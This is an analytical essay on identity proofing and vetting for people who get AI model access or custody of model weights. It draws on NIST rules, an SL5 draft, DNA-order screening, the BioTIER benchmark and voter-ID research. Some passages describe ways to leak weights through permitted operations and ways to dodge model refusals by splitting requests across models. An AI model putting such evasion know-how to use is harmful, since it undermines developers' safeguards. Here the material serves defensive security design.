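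The referee meets the applicant in person or by live video. Suppose a woman's passport is in her maiden name and her employment contract is in her married name. The referee examines her marriage certificate, checks as far as possible that it is genuine, and compares the other details in all three documents. If official records are unavailable, NIST lets the referee compare the weaker documents with the strongest one. The referee then records why the case needed special treatment, what the applicant showed, which checks she completed and the decision, and any refusal must come with reasons.

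Referees learn to recognise forgeries and to compare faces, including those of twins and relatives, and NIST wants these skills reassessed every year. They also look for signs that an applicant is confused or under somebody else's control. An interpreter may help the applicant, but NIST sets no requirements for interpreters, so a developer should supply its own interpreter because a friend of the applicant might coach her.

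Because referees use their own judgment, applicants can get approved by bribing them, deceiving them or winning their sympathy. NIST requires controls against collusion by anyone who can influence an identity-proofing decision. When an applicant would have custody of model weights, a developer could choose a second referee at random and have the two decide separately.

Referees suit every kind of account, but it is less clear whether they suit custody of model weights. NIST recommends them for people who can't meet identity assurance levels 1 and 2, and mentions them only in passing at level 3. A referee could reasonably explain a discrepancy between two good documents from a future custodian, but letting the referee excuse her from having good documents would lower the standard.

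### Someone who vouches for the applicant

An applicant reference is a person who speaks for the applicant but, unlike a referee, has no power to decide. The reference may confirm a fact such as the applicant's name, explain a circumstance such as homelessness, or vouch for the applicant's identity when documents are missing. Some voting systems also use vouching.

NIST requires a reference, meaning someone who vouches for an applicant, to pass identity proofing at the same level as the applicant or higher. The checking body must record the reference's role and explain the legal consequences of vouching. It may also ask for proof of the relationship, such as a professional certificate. It must accept references for applicants under 18, who often have few documents.

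Identity proofing confirms who made the statement, so the police have a name if it was false, but it can't confirm that the statement was true. The Serbian company allegedly hired one impostor on the recommendation of another.

NIST's rules on references are written for levels 1 and 2. References are a reasonable basis for an ordinary account, and perhaps for one with modestly reduced safeguards if the developer watches it closely. They should not replace a custodian's documents, but a developer could still use them to settle smaller questions, such as whether two spellings of a name belong to the same person.

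### Proofing in person

Meeting applicants in person helps when a camera or software keeps them from proving their identity online. A person with a tremor may not be able to photograph a card, and a person whose appearance has changed may fail an automated photo comparison every time. NIST describes a code that lets an applicant begin online and finish in person, without starting again after a failed selfie. The code contains at least 64 random bits, which makes it impractical to guess.

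NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* allows several ways to connect a person with a document, even at level 3. If someone's face no longer resembles the photograph, the checker can instead compare their fingerprint with one stored on the document or in the issuer's records, which is no weaker as evidence. But not every country stores fingerprints, and when none is stored, a trained agent must compare the face with the photograph by eye.

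For an account, she could also use the mailed code that level 2 allows, but level 3 does not.

Applicants who live far away can use the video kiosks that level 3 allows, which a developer might place in a partner's office abroad. The agent must see everything the applicant does, and technicians must inspect the kiosk for tampering. A kiosk is safer than a video call to the applicant's own laptop, where an attacker can feed fake video into the connection.

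In-person proofing is suitable for every level of access, including custody. It doesn't help people who arrive without a usable document or whose only difficulty is working alone.

### Borrowing an institution

An independent researcher can look for a sponsor, such as a university, a professional body or a non-profit that tests models. The sponsor confirms who she is and what she is working on, signs a contract with the developer and names a contact the developer can call at night. It must also tell the developer promptly when she leaves. If she misuses the access, the developer can suspend the sponsor's other researchers as well, which gives the sponsor a reason to choose researchers carefully.

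Sponsorship is only as reliable as the sponsor's own identity checks. A staffing firm that supplied workers under stolen identities also vouched for them. A small non-profit may not know how to examine a passport, and a university department may vouch for a friend of a friend. A professional body that accredits researchers would be a better sponsor if it checked their identities itself, and it could do this without giving the developer their names.

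The developer can usually rely on a sponsor it has examined once to vet people for accounts with reduced safeguards, but it should vet people itself before giving them custody of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues take this view of outside developers in the SL5 draft, which assigns Sensitivity Levels to those developers' staff just as it does to a company's own employees.

Relying on sponsors can also hinder research, because a sponsor that depends on the developer's goodwill may not want to back someone whose work embarrasses the developer. Developers should accept several unrelated sponsors and keep a route to access for individuals who have none.

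### Checking the request as well as the person

Independent biologists face the same obstacle when they buy synthetic DNA. Suppliers generally screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with the genes of dangerous organisms. If nothing matches, the supplier needs to know little more than who is paying and where to send the order. When there is a match, staff ask what the customer wants the DNA for and whether they have a suitable laboratory.

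Buyers of synthetic genes still need an institution for some orders. In 2017 the screening protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry association, reserved genes from regulated pathogens for recognised laboratories, universities, research non-profits and companies. Some suppliers also refuse to deal with private individuals at all. But the principle of requiring an institution only when a customer orders something dangerous is useful, because it lets an unaffiliated biologist do a good deal of work before then.

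Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, apply a similar idea to questions that people ask AI models about biology. They divide the subject into three sets:

- ordinary biology and well-known facts about risky subjects, which a model should always discuss
- research with real potential for misuse, such as detailed methods for engineering viruses, which a model could discuss with verified scientists
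- a very small set of the most dangerous information, including ways to evade DNA screening, which a model should refuse to almost everyone

Biosecurity specialists could get the third set only after further vetting, and mainly to test whether a model's safeguards work. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 test questions to show where the boundaries between the sets lie. Of these, 144 belong to the first set, 149 to the second and 249 to the third, so the share of dangerous material is deliberately much larger in the benchmark than in biology as a whole.

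A scheme like this would help people without credentials even if it never verified them, because narrower refusals would mean fewer people needed an exception. Developers often block whole areas of biology to be safe, and a scientist at a university may get an exception that one without a university cannot. *BioTIER* is a way to test refusals, though, not a record of an access scheme in operation. Marshall and colleagues don't settle how a developer should recognise a legitimate scientist, which is the difficult part for an independent one.

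The developer could similarly let an unaffiliated security researcher use the model to look for flaws in one program, with the owner's permission, instead of giving her access to the model's full cyber capabilities. If she used the model on another program, the developer would know she had gone beyond the agreement.

People can get around narrow limits by splitting a dangerous request into parts. A DNA customer can order pieces from several suppliers, and Marshall and colleagues warn that users can collect parts of an answer from models with different rules. Common rules across developers would reduce this, but a patient user could still combine many individually harmless answers from one account.

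The DNA precedent is also of little use for custody of model weights, because a supplier can sell a harmless gene and withhold a dangerous one, while anyone who holds the weights has access to all of the model's capabilities.

### Starting before the vetting ends

Background checks on a recent migrant can take months, and some answers may never arrive. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would let the person start work in the meantime with provisional access, but it leaves the compensating controls to a separate framework document. A sensible company would record what information is still missing, choose restrictions that address that gap, and set a date for a decision.

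Restrictions on a person's access should address what could not be verified about them. If nobody has confirmed where an engineer worked before 2023, keeping her off every system that can copy weights makes that gap much less important, while limiting her to office hours does nothing. NIST requires identity checkers that rely on compensating fraud controls to record them as departures from the standard and tell every organisation that depends on the result. An AI company could do the same internally, so that the engineer's next manager doesn't assume her vetting is complete.

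Provisional access is suitable for work on internal interfaces and for changes to training code that a fully vetted colleague reviews. It should not allow a developer to approve such changes or copy weights. The main danger is that everybody forgets the access is provisional. If the developer does good work for a year, a busy manager may give them more access to meet a deadline, and the company will have waived its vetting without anyone deciding to.

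### Work from which no weights can leave

Some research requires access to a model's internals but not a copy of the model. The main example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. The SL5 draft places this research inside the Weight Enclave because the research needs direct access to the weights.

Because the enclave runs only tested and signed code, someone without custody can write experiments elsewhere for a custodian to run. Thiergart and colleagues also require outside code to pass through a separate staging area, where software scans it for hidden attacks, before it enters the protected network.

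The limit on data leaving the enclave matters more than the researcher's good intentions. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and she may take out 10 megabytes of results a day. Even if she used her whole allowance to steal the weights, copying them all would take about 274 years. At a gigabyte a day, it would take less than three. Charts and summary statistics fit within the lower limit, but raw recordings of a model's internals may be too large. Recording 10,000 two-byte numbers for each of 1,000 tokens in each of 100 layers produces two gigabytes, so she would have to analyse the recordings inside the enclave and take out only the findings.

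Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which operations that are each permitted combine to leak data, and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent them. Reviewers therefore have to consider what a researcher's programs do together as well as individually. The programs should also have read-only access to the weights. No limit on data will prevent the researcher from remembering what she learns about how the company builds its models.

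Physical visits take more staff time, because a researcher without custody needs an escort and would presumably not count towards the two authorised people who must be present. A full-time visitor would take up all of one custodian's time and require another custodian nearby, so it makes sense for visitors to prepare their work outside and come in for a few hours a week.

### A researcher with an expired passport

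Suppose a machine-learning researcher fled her country and the United States granted her asylum. Her passport has since expired, and she won't ask her embassy to renew it because officials at home might punish her family. An AI company hires her to study what happens inside a model when it deceives a user.

Suppose a company employs a refugee whose passport would fail a remote check. Her employment authorisation card should be enough if she only wants an OpenAI account. For her job, the company requires NIST identity assurance level 3, which she can meet without an exception. Her US refugee travel document is strong evidence and her bank account is fair evidence, which together satisfy the NIST evidence requirement. Her social security number can serve as the government identifier. An agent at the company's office inspects the travel document and enrols her in person.

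The company shouldn't rely on the travel document and the bank's identification alone, because her bank probably identified her from that same document. If she had applied for asylum under a false name, both would repeat it. Her expired passport could help because its chip holds a name and photograph digitally signed by her home country. A match would show that she used this identity before she left, but it would not rule out an identity invented by that country to send her as a spy.

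An applicant's surname has an extra letter in her passport. A trusted referee looks at her asylum papers, which give both spellings, and records the explanation. Her former supervisor passes an identity check, then confirms that she published under the older spelling. The referee uses his statement only to settle the spelling.

She doesn't count as a foreign person under US export law, because the grant of asylum makes her a protected person. The company therefore needs no export licence for her, though it might need one if her claim were still pending.

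Vetting her is harder, because the company can't write to her old university without revealing where she lives, and people there might be afraid to answer honestly. It can speak separately to former colleagues who have left the country, compare their accounts with hers, and look for her name in conference programmes and old papers. It can investigate her three years in the United States in the usual way. The results might be good evidence of an ordinary career, but a state preparing an agent could arrange much of that evidence.

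In the meantime, she spends her first few weeks working with an open-weight model on an ordinary computer, since nobody needs to guard weights that anyone can download. She gives the model tasks in which it sometimes deceives a user, records its internal numbers, and trains a small program to tell the deceptive cases from the honest ones. Once this works, she adapts the code for the company's own model. Two colleagues review it, the enclave runs it, and she receives a table showing how often the program was right.

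She never handles the weights, and her research question doesn't require her to. But an idea she could test in ten minutes on the open model may take two days of testing and signing, and this delay hinders the unplanned exploration that leads to some discoveries in this field. A fully vetted colleague would face the same rule inside the enclave, but could enter the protected area without an escort and approve operations on the weights.

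After six months, the company decides whether to give her custody of the weights. If vetting has resolved the company's questions and her job requires custody, she gets it on the same terms as anyone else, including dual authorisation. If important questions remain, she keeps the access she has. The company then tells her in writing what is missing, as far as it can, and reviews the decision whenever new evidence appears and at least once a year.

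### Does this keep people junior for ever?

One objection is that "not yet" may mean "never". A war may have destroyed the records of her early life, and nothing she does in San Francisco will restore them. Meanwhile, younger colleagues become custodians because they grew up in places where records can still be checked. If senior jobs require custody, the company has in effect limited her career because of where she was born, even without a nationality rule.

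Some gaps in a person's record close with time. Someone who arrived in the country at 25 has ten years of checkable history by 35, and a company can set the same minimum period for everyone, including citizens who spent years abroad. Time helps young applicants too. This protection is far from perfect, since the impostor at the Atlanta blockchain company allegedly waited 15 months before stealing, and a patient intelligence service could wait longer. Ten years of good conduct is some evidence of an employee's loyalty, but it can't fully replace an investigation of the first 25 years.

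The company can also stop treating custody of the weights as a promotion. Moving and guarding files is a specialised job that a research director may never need to do. Our researcher could lead a team, choose its experiments and be first author on its papers while somebody else approves operations on the weights. Her pay and promotion should not depend on whether she has unsupervised access.

That promise is only believable if few jobs need custody. If most research ran on the protected network, anyone the company couldn't clear would need an escort every day and would soon become an inconvenience, regardless of any fairness policy. Good interfaces are therefore partly a matter of fairness, because the company doesn't have to exclude people it can't clear from tasks that researchers can do without custody.

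A few people will still never qualify for custody of the weights, though they have done nothing wrong. Making an exception for them would be kind, but others could exploit it. If the company accepted a story about burned hometown records in place of evidence, a foreign intelligence service could invent the same story and would have a strong reason to do so.

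## Where the comparison with voter identification fails

In Delaware, a voter who arrives at the polls without identification signs a declaration that she is the person on the voter list, and her vote counts. An AI company has to refuse that kind of unsupported statement from anyone who is about to be given custody of model weights.

Two natural arguments from voter identification to AI rely on claims about voting that are only partly true, and both treat an ordinary AI account and custody of a model's weights as the same thing. One is that if people have to show ID even to vote, they should have to show it before they get control of a powerful model. The other is that if ID rules keep eligible citizens from voting, identity checks will keep legitimate engineers and researchers away from AI. Neither argument seems to be anyone's published position.

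### What happens to voters without ID

In the United States, 36 states ask voters for identification at the polls. Ballotpedia's *10 states have amended their voter ID laws so far this year* (2025) counted 24 that asked for photo identification and 12 that also accepted documents without a photo, such as a bank statement. The other 14 states and Washington, D.C., don't normally ask for documents. According to *Voter Verification Without ID Documents*, a guide from the National Conference of State Legislatures, voters in California give their name and address and sign the poll book. New Mexico accepts a spoken name, address and date of birth as identification, and stops asking even for that when the wait exceeds 45 minutes.

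So not everyone must show ID to vote. Even where the law asks for ID, the rules for people without it matter most. These examples come from NCSL's *Voter ID Laws*, which describes the rules in 2025.

| State | What a voter without accepted ID can do | When her vote counts |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Sign a statement that she is the person on the list | At once |
| Iowa | Bring another registered voter from the precinct, who swears to her identity and residence | At once |
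| Alabama | Find two election officials who can identify her and will swear to it | At once |
| Florida | Cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside | After officials confirm she is eligible and match her signature with the one on file |
| Georgia | Cast a provisional ballot | After she shows photo ID at a county office within three days |
| Indiana | Cast a provisional ballot | After she shows ID by noon the next Monday, or swears that she can't get it because she is poor or objects to photographs on religious grounds |

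NCSL calls the laws in Georgia and Indiana strict because a voter without ID must take a further step after election day for her ballot to count. It calls the other four non-strict because at least some voters without ID can have their ballots counted without taking any further step.

### The case for asking

Supporters of voter ID laws argue that these laws deter people from voting in someone else's name and give everyone more reason to trust the result. In *Coverage of voter ID* (2024), the UK's local government ministry (MHCLG) defended the photo-ID rule as a reasonable response to the "inexcusable potential for voter fraud" in the old system.

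The word "potential" matters because impersonation can leave very little trace. If a man votes in the name of a neighbour who stays at home, the neighbour never finds out and nobody complains. Supporters can fairly say that a short list of known cases doesn't prove there were few cases.

Voter identification laws also have public support. Ballotpedia's *Arguments for and against voter identification laws* quotes a Pew survey in which 95% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats favoured requiring government-issued photo ID. In 2008 the US Supreme Court upheld Indiana's law in *Crawford v. Marion County Election Board*. MIT Election Lab explains that the court accepted that states have a reasonable interest in preventing fraud but left room for later challenges by voters who could show specific harm.

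A federal bill to require ID for voting and proof of citizenship for registration passed the House of Representatives 218 to 213 in February 2026. By August, it had stalled in Congress, while at least six states were putting related questions to their voters (Swasey, 2026, *Several states will decide voter ID ballot measures this year*).

Some supporters of voter ID laws also want the state to help people get ID. The model law in *Voter ID*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, requires photo ID from every voter but also requires the state to issue a free card to anyone without one. For people who can't travel, the state must provide transport to the ID office or send a vehicle to their homes.

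### How many impostors, and how many people without papers

Great Britain had no general photo-ID rule in 2019. In a statement published by the London Assembly, a member who opposes the present rule put the number of alleged impersonations at polling stations that year at 33, out of more than 58 million votes. This is a count of complaints, so it may include mistaken ones and leaves out impersonations that nobody noticed.

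The number of people without documents is much larger, but it depends heavily on which documents the law requires. *How We Can Know Who Lacks the Proof of Identity*, from the University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement, explains the origin of the figure that politicians and journalists often cite, 21.3 million US citizens without easy access to proof of citizenship such as a passport or birth certificate. Many of them may have a driving licence and could vote under an ordinary photo-ID law, so the figure is a poor guide to the effects of the laws in the table.

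Earlier studies estimated that 5% to 19% of eligible voters, depending on the state, had no ID accepted at the polls. The University of Manchester estimated the share in Britain at about 5%. Some of those people were only waiting for a new passport or licence.

### What strict laws did to turnout and fraud

Whether people without ID stop voting is a separate question. Cantoni and Pons (2019) studied it in *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, using about 1.6 billion observations covering nearly every American of voting age in the six national elections from 2008 to 2018.

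Cantoni and Pons compared changes in turnout rather than levels, because states with strict laws already differed from other states before the laws existed. If turnout rose by two percentage points in states that adopted a strict law and by three points elsewhere, their method would attribute a loss of one point to the law. This works only if turnout in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. They checked the elections before each law and found no sign that the trends differed.

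Their most demanding estimates, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of a strict law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | −0.1 | −2.3 to +2.1 |
| Turnout | −0.1 | −3.0 to +2.8 |
| Non-white turnout relative to white | +1.4 | −0.5 to +3.2 |

The estimates are close to zero or positive, but the interval for turnout includes a fall of three percentage points, which would be a lot of people. A narrower comparison of neighbouring counties on either side of a state border ruled out a fall of more than half a point.

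The laws didn't visibly reduce fraud either. Cantoni and Pons checked two databases, one from a student journalism project with 0.08 cases a year per 100,000 residents and one from the Heritage Foundation with 0.02. Neither showed a significant decline after a strict law. Both databases are incomplete, and a stricter check might expose more fraud while preventing some, so this is weaker evidence than the turnout result. Surveys also showed no significant change in how fair people thought elections were.

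The average effect of zero is awkward for both sides of the voting debate, and it is weak evidence that checks on AI access would do no harm. It can hide people whom a law did stop, because Cantoni and Pons couldn't tell which voters lacked ID. Political parties also seem to have responded to the laws. Non-white voters in states with strict laws became 4.7 percentage points more likely to report that a campaign had contacted them, which may have added about a third of a point to their turnout. Engineers who fail an identity check would get no such help from political parties.

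The research isn't settled. MIT Election Lab cites other studies, including work by the US Government Accountability Office, that associate strict photo-ID laws with lower turnout, and notes that the results depend on the data and statistical methods.

### The people Britain turned away

Polling staff in Great Britain counted refusals directly when photo ID became compulsory. According to the Electoral Commission, which oversees UK elections, staff at first turned away 0.25% of the people who came to vote in person in the July 2024 general election. Two thirds of them came back with ID. The rest, about 16,000 people or 0.08% of those who came to vote in person, did not vote.

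The first elections under the rule, in May 2023, had gone worse. The BBC's *ID rules stopped 14,000 people voting, watchdog finds* reported that 0.25% of those who came to vote never managed to, and that ethnic minorities and unemployed people seemed more likely to be turned away.

A count of voters turned away at polling stations misses those who stay at home because they lack ID. In the University of Manchester's 2023 survey, about 0.5% of voters said staff had turned them away, while about 2% said they hadn't voted because they knew they lacked the right ID. For the 2024 general election, the researchers estimated that the rule had turned away or kept away 1.3% of electors. That is over half a million people, more than thirty times the official count of 16,000 lost votes. The true number could be lower, since some people who blamed the ID rule might not have voted anyway, but the official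 count is almost certainly too small.

Observers report different figures. Democracy Volunteers, which sends observers to polling stations, saw staff turn away 273 of 13,179 voters (2.07%) in England in May 2026, compared with 1.29% in 2024. Its observers stayed at each polling station for 30 to 45 minutes, so they couldn't know how many people came back that evening.

The effect of voter ID on trust is also unclear. Mortimer (2026), in *Voter ID Has Damaged Trust in UK Elections, Study Finds*, reported on academic research that found young, low-income and trans voters among the groups hardest hit. Lowther (2026), in *Learning from the 2026 elections*, summarised an official report on that year's English local elections, which found strong public confidence and the highest comparable turnout for a decade. Both can be true, since confidence can stay high overall while falling among the people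 the rule affects most. Neither gives an AI company much reason to expect that a visible ID check will reassure the public.

### A right and a job

An adult who meets the rules on citizenship, age and residence is entitled to vote before she meets any official. The official at the desk has to check that she is the person on the list. If she is, he must give her a ballot, and he should not ask whether she will use it wisely.

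A voter who proves their identity is entitled to vote, but nobody is entitled to custody of a model's weights. A company grants custody because a particular job requires it and should withdraw it when the job ends. After confirming someone's identity, the company still has to vet them.

The argument "ID even for voting, so surely for AI" reaches a sensible conclusion about custodians for a bad reason. Poll workers check ID because identity is nearly all they need to know about a voter. An AI company needs to know much more about a custodian, so an ID check alone would be far from enough.

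The opposite argument also fails, because "eligible people" means something different in the two cases. A state that wrongly refuses a voter takes away a right she already had, whereas a good engineer whom a company wrongly refuses custody of model weights loses an opportunity, though the refusal may still be unfair to her.

In both cases, though, the people who write the rules may gain from whom they exclude. Cantoni and Pons note that legislators have a reason to restrict voting when the people affected would support their rivals. A developer may likewise have a reason to exclude an evaluator who has embarrassed it. Voters and evaluators therefore both have good reason to want someone else to set the criteria.

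### One vote and one copy

Someone who wants to steal a model has to succeed only once, but supporters of a candidate who is 1,000 votes behind would need to impersonate more than 1,000 voters at polling stations to change the result. If each attempt carried an independent 1% chance of exposure, the chance that nobody would notice any of the first 1,000 would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

A single impostor can also do more harm with model weights than at a polling station, where one extra vote rarely changes the result. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model. Election officials can therefore accept a small error rate among millions of voters, but a company with 30 custodians can't accept even one impostor, an error rate of about 3%.

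### Setting a ballot aside

When an election official doesn't know whether a voter is eligible, he can let her cast a provisional ballot, which is kept in an envelope until her eligibility is decided. If she turns out to be eligible, her vote counts as much as anyone else's. Otherwise, it has no effect.

Election officials can keep a provisional ballot sealed until they verify the voter's identity, but access to model weights takes effect immediately. If a company lets an engineer copy the weights on Monday and discovers on Friday that her passport was forged, she will already have had them for four days.

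A company can set aside a request, though, much as election officials set aside a provisional ballot. If an engineer writes a change to the training code before her identity check is finished, the company can hold the change until it has confirmed her identity and a colleague has reviewed the code.

Delay also does less harm at an AI company than in an election. Elections have a deadline, so a voter in Georgia who finds her passport a week late loses her vote, while an engineer who does the same starts working with the weights a week late. The company therefore has less excuse than an election official for refusing someone outright when it could wait for better evidence.

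### Secret votes and logged commands

In one respect, the case for checking identity beforehand is stronger for voting than for control over model weights. Secret ballots are meant to keep votes from being linked to voters, so if officials discover an impostor after he has voted, they usually can't find his ballot and remove it. Checking his identity before he votes may be their only chance to stop him.

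An AI account leaves a record of every request, unless the customer has arranged otherwise. The developer can give someone an account after a light check, watch what she does, and ask for a passport or close the account if something looks wrong.

Checking a voter's identity beforehand matters because ballots are secret, so an improper vote can't be identified and removed once it is cast. A company can log the commands of a custodian of model weights, but checking the custodian's identity beforehand still matters because the log can't bring back a copied file.

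Ballot secrecy also protects voters from employers, relatives and officials who might punish them for how they voted. A custodian of model weights has no similar claim to hide the commands she runs from her employer. It is therefore an ordinary precaution to monitor custodians in ways that would be outrageous in a polling booth.

### Millions of voters, a few hundred custodians

Judging by Electoral Commission figures, about 19 million people voted in person in Great Britain in July 2024. If officials had spent half a day checking each voter's identity, they would have needed more than nine million working days. At the same rate, a company could check 300 candidates for custody of model weights in 150 working days.

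Much smaller costs than that matter to election offices. *What's on the Horizon for Remote Voter Identity Verification?*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a US think tank, cites a cost of up to $26.47 per postal ballot when staff have to check the signature and then help the voter correct it. An AI company can easily afford to spend a thousand times as much on a custodian.

Opponents of voter ID often object that rushed staff apply the rules unevenly, and MIT Election Lab cites at least two studies of poll workers suggesting this is common. The objection is much weaker when a trained agent has a whole afternoon to check each person. But a company with only six unusual cases a year also has a duty to consider each one on its merits, because it lacks the time pressure that partly excuses an election official for applying a rule mechanically.

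### How sure a checker has to be

A calculation shows how these differences change the decision. Let p be the chance that an applicant is an impostor, given what the checker knows about her. Let R be the harm from refusing a genuine applicant, and A the harm from admitting an impostor.

If the checker admits her, the expected cost is pA. If he refuses her, it is (1 − p)R. Refusal is the better choice when

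pA > (1 − p)R

which rearranges to

p > p\* = R / (R + A)

The threshold p\* depends only on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. The ratios in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured R or A for custody of model weights.

| How much worse it is to admit an impostor | Refuse if the chance of an impostor is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 100 times worse | About 1% |
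| 1,000 times worse | About 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 times worse | About one in a million |

Voting belongs near the top of the table. Refusing a genuine vote and accepting a false one each make the count wrong by one. Anyone who thinks denying a citizen the right to vote is worse than miscounting by one would set the threshold above 50%.

The chance that a voter who arrives without ID is an impostor is probably very small. Suppose that honest people without ID would have cast 0.25% of the 58 million votes in 2019, matching the share of voters whom staff initially turned away in 2024, and that all 33 alleged impostors would also have come without ID. About one in 4,400 of the people without ID would then have been an impostor. If a hundred times as many impostors had gone unnoticed, the figure would still be only about 2%. On these numbers, it is right to let people without ID sign an affidavit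 instead of turning them away for good.

Custody of model weights belongs near the bottom of the range of thresholds. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, and an identity check stops 98% of impostors and no honest people. The chance that someone who passes is an impostor is then about one in 50,000. If the threshold is one in a million, that chance is twenty times too high, and under the formula the company would have to refuse everyone, including people with perfect documents.

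The solution is to reduce A. If dual authorisation and limits on copying cut the damage an impostor can do to a thousandth, A falls from a million times R to a thousand times R, and the threshold rises to about one in 1,000. The probability that an applicant who passes the same check is an impostor is then comfortably below the threshold. The formula is probably most useful to an AI company for showing that no affordable identity check can make it safe to give one person unlimited control.

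The formula also treats admission and refusal as the only options, although the checker can often ask for another document or offer narrower access. And it adds up harms without accounting for who bears them. If nearly all the wrongly refused applicants are refugees, the total harm may look small, but the policy may still be unjust.

### Where ordinary accounts belong

Giving someone an ordinary AI account is much more like letting them vote than like giving them custody of model weights. Millions of people want an account, most of them are harmless, and a mistake about any one of them does limited damage. The developer's safeguards stay in place whoever uses the account. If admitting an impostor does only a quarter as much harm as refusing a genuine user, the developer should refuse an applicant only when the probability that they are an impostor exceeds 80%, so it should hardly ever turn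 someone away for lacking identity documents.

In some ways the case for requiring ID is even weaker for a chatbot account than for voting, since the developer can close an account and needs millions of customers. On the other hand, being refused an account is less serious than losing a vote, because nobody has a constitutional right to a particular company's chatbot and someone refused by one company may get an account with another. Refusal would become more serious if people came to need these accounts for work or public services and every large developer used the same checks.

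The closest parallel is probably the rule against voting twice. Poll workers need to check that each person votes only once, and a developer may need to check that one customer isn't using a thousand accounts to train an imitation of its model. An anonymous credential would be enough for the developer's check.

Mass checks on accounts would probably also reproduce problems that election offices have with postal votes, such as rejecting some groups more often than others. The Bipartisan Policy Center quotes figures from litigation over California's 2016 election, in which officials rejected 0.88% of postal ballots from Latino voters, 0.61% from Asian-American voters and 0.45% from other voters. With a million applicants in each group, even these small percentages would mean 8,800, 6,100 and 4,500 refusals.

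Checks against commercial databases leave larger gaps. They can confirm the identity of about 80% of Americans, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, and tend to miss young people and people with little banking history. A developer that relied on such a check alone could fail to verify about 200,000 of a million American applicants. Verification companies deal with this by giving people who fail one kind of check a different kind, which they call step-up verification.

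Accounts with reduced safeguards fall in between. If a wrongly admitted user could do a hundred times as much harm as a wrongly refused one would suffer, the threshold is about 1%. That is strict enough to justify asking for a passport, but loose enough that someone without one should get a proper chance to prove her identity another way.

### What AI developers can take from elections

Both sides of the voter ID dispute accept that whoever demands a credential should make sure people can get one, and nothing about AI weakens that principle. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, reported that advocates for voting access generally accept ID requirements if people have enough options. The Heritage Foundation wants strict photo ID and would make the state pay for it.

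Making a credential free is easier than getting people to learn about it and apply for it. Britain offers voters a free Voter Authority Certificate, and the Electoral Commission received 210,000 applications for it in the eighteen months before the 2024 general election, fewer than it had expected. People used only about 26,000 certificates on polling day. The Electoral Commission's *Remember to bring photo ID on polling day* reports a February 2026 survey in which 55% of people in areas with elections that May didn't know they could get free ID. Of those without photo ID, only 38% felt confident about how to apply.

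A developer should therefore tell applicants about free help on the page where their verification fails, rather than in a help article they may not find. OpenAI, for instance, could waive the paid-plan requirement for independent researchers who apply for its cyber models and send them a free security key. An employer should pay all of a future custodian's verification costs, including replacement documents and travel to the enrolment office.

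Developers should also have to offer applicants another way to prove the same thing. For custody of model weights, the alternative must be as convincing as the usual proof. Some details of election law are worth copying even for custody. Iowa lets a registered voter swear to the identity of only two people on an election day, which limits the damage one liar can do. A company that lets employees vouch for small facts about applicants could set a similar limit and look closely at any employee who keeps reaching it.

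People who are told why they were refused can often fix the problem. Two thirds of the people whom British polling staff first turned away in July 2024 came back and voted, because they knew what was missing and had until the evening to fetch it. The Bipartisan Policy Center recommends that states notify postal voters whose ballots are rejected and give them time to correct the problem, after election day if necessary. A developer that tells an applicant only that it couldn't verify her denies her the same chance. When developers do give reasons, appeals serve the smaller group who brought the right evidence and still failed.

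Developers also need to find out whom they refuse, and British experience shows how easily this information can be lost. The UK Government's *IPSOS Public Opinion Research Report* explains that the law required an evaluation of the ID rule at the May 2023 local elections and the first two general elections after its introduction. According to the Electoral Commission's *Post poll statement* (2026), officials in England had no legal duty to record the rule's effects at the May 2026 elections, when it was still in force, although some councils might do so voluntarily.

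For accounts, a developer could publish how many people start an identity check, how many fail, how many later pass and how many give up. It would also need to survey people who never applied. Official records, though precise, cover only the people who turn up, and the Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement regards those who don't as the most important group to understand. If AI applicants behave at all like British voters in 2023, several people could be discouraged for every one who fails a check.

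Statistics are much less useful for custodians than for voters. If a company considers 30 people in a year and refuses two, both from the same country, the numbers are too small to show whether it treated the two fairly. Somebody outside the team that made the decisions should read both files.
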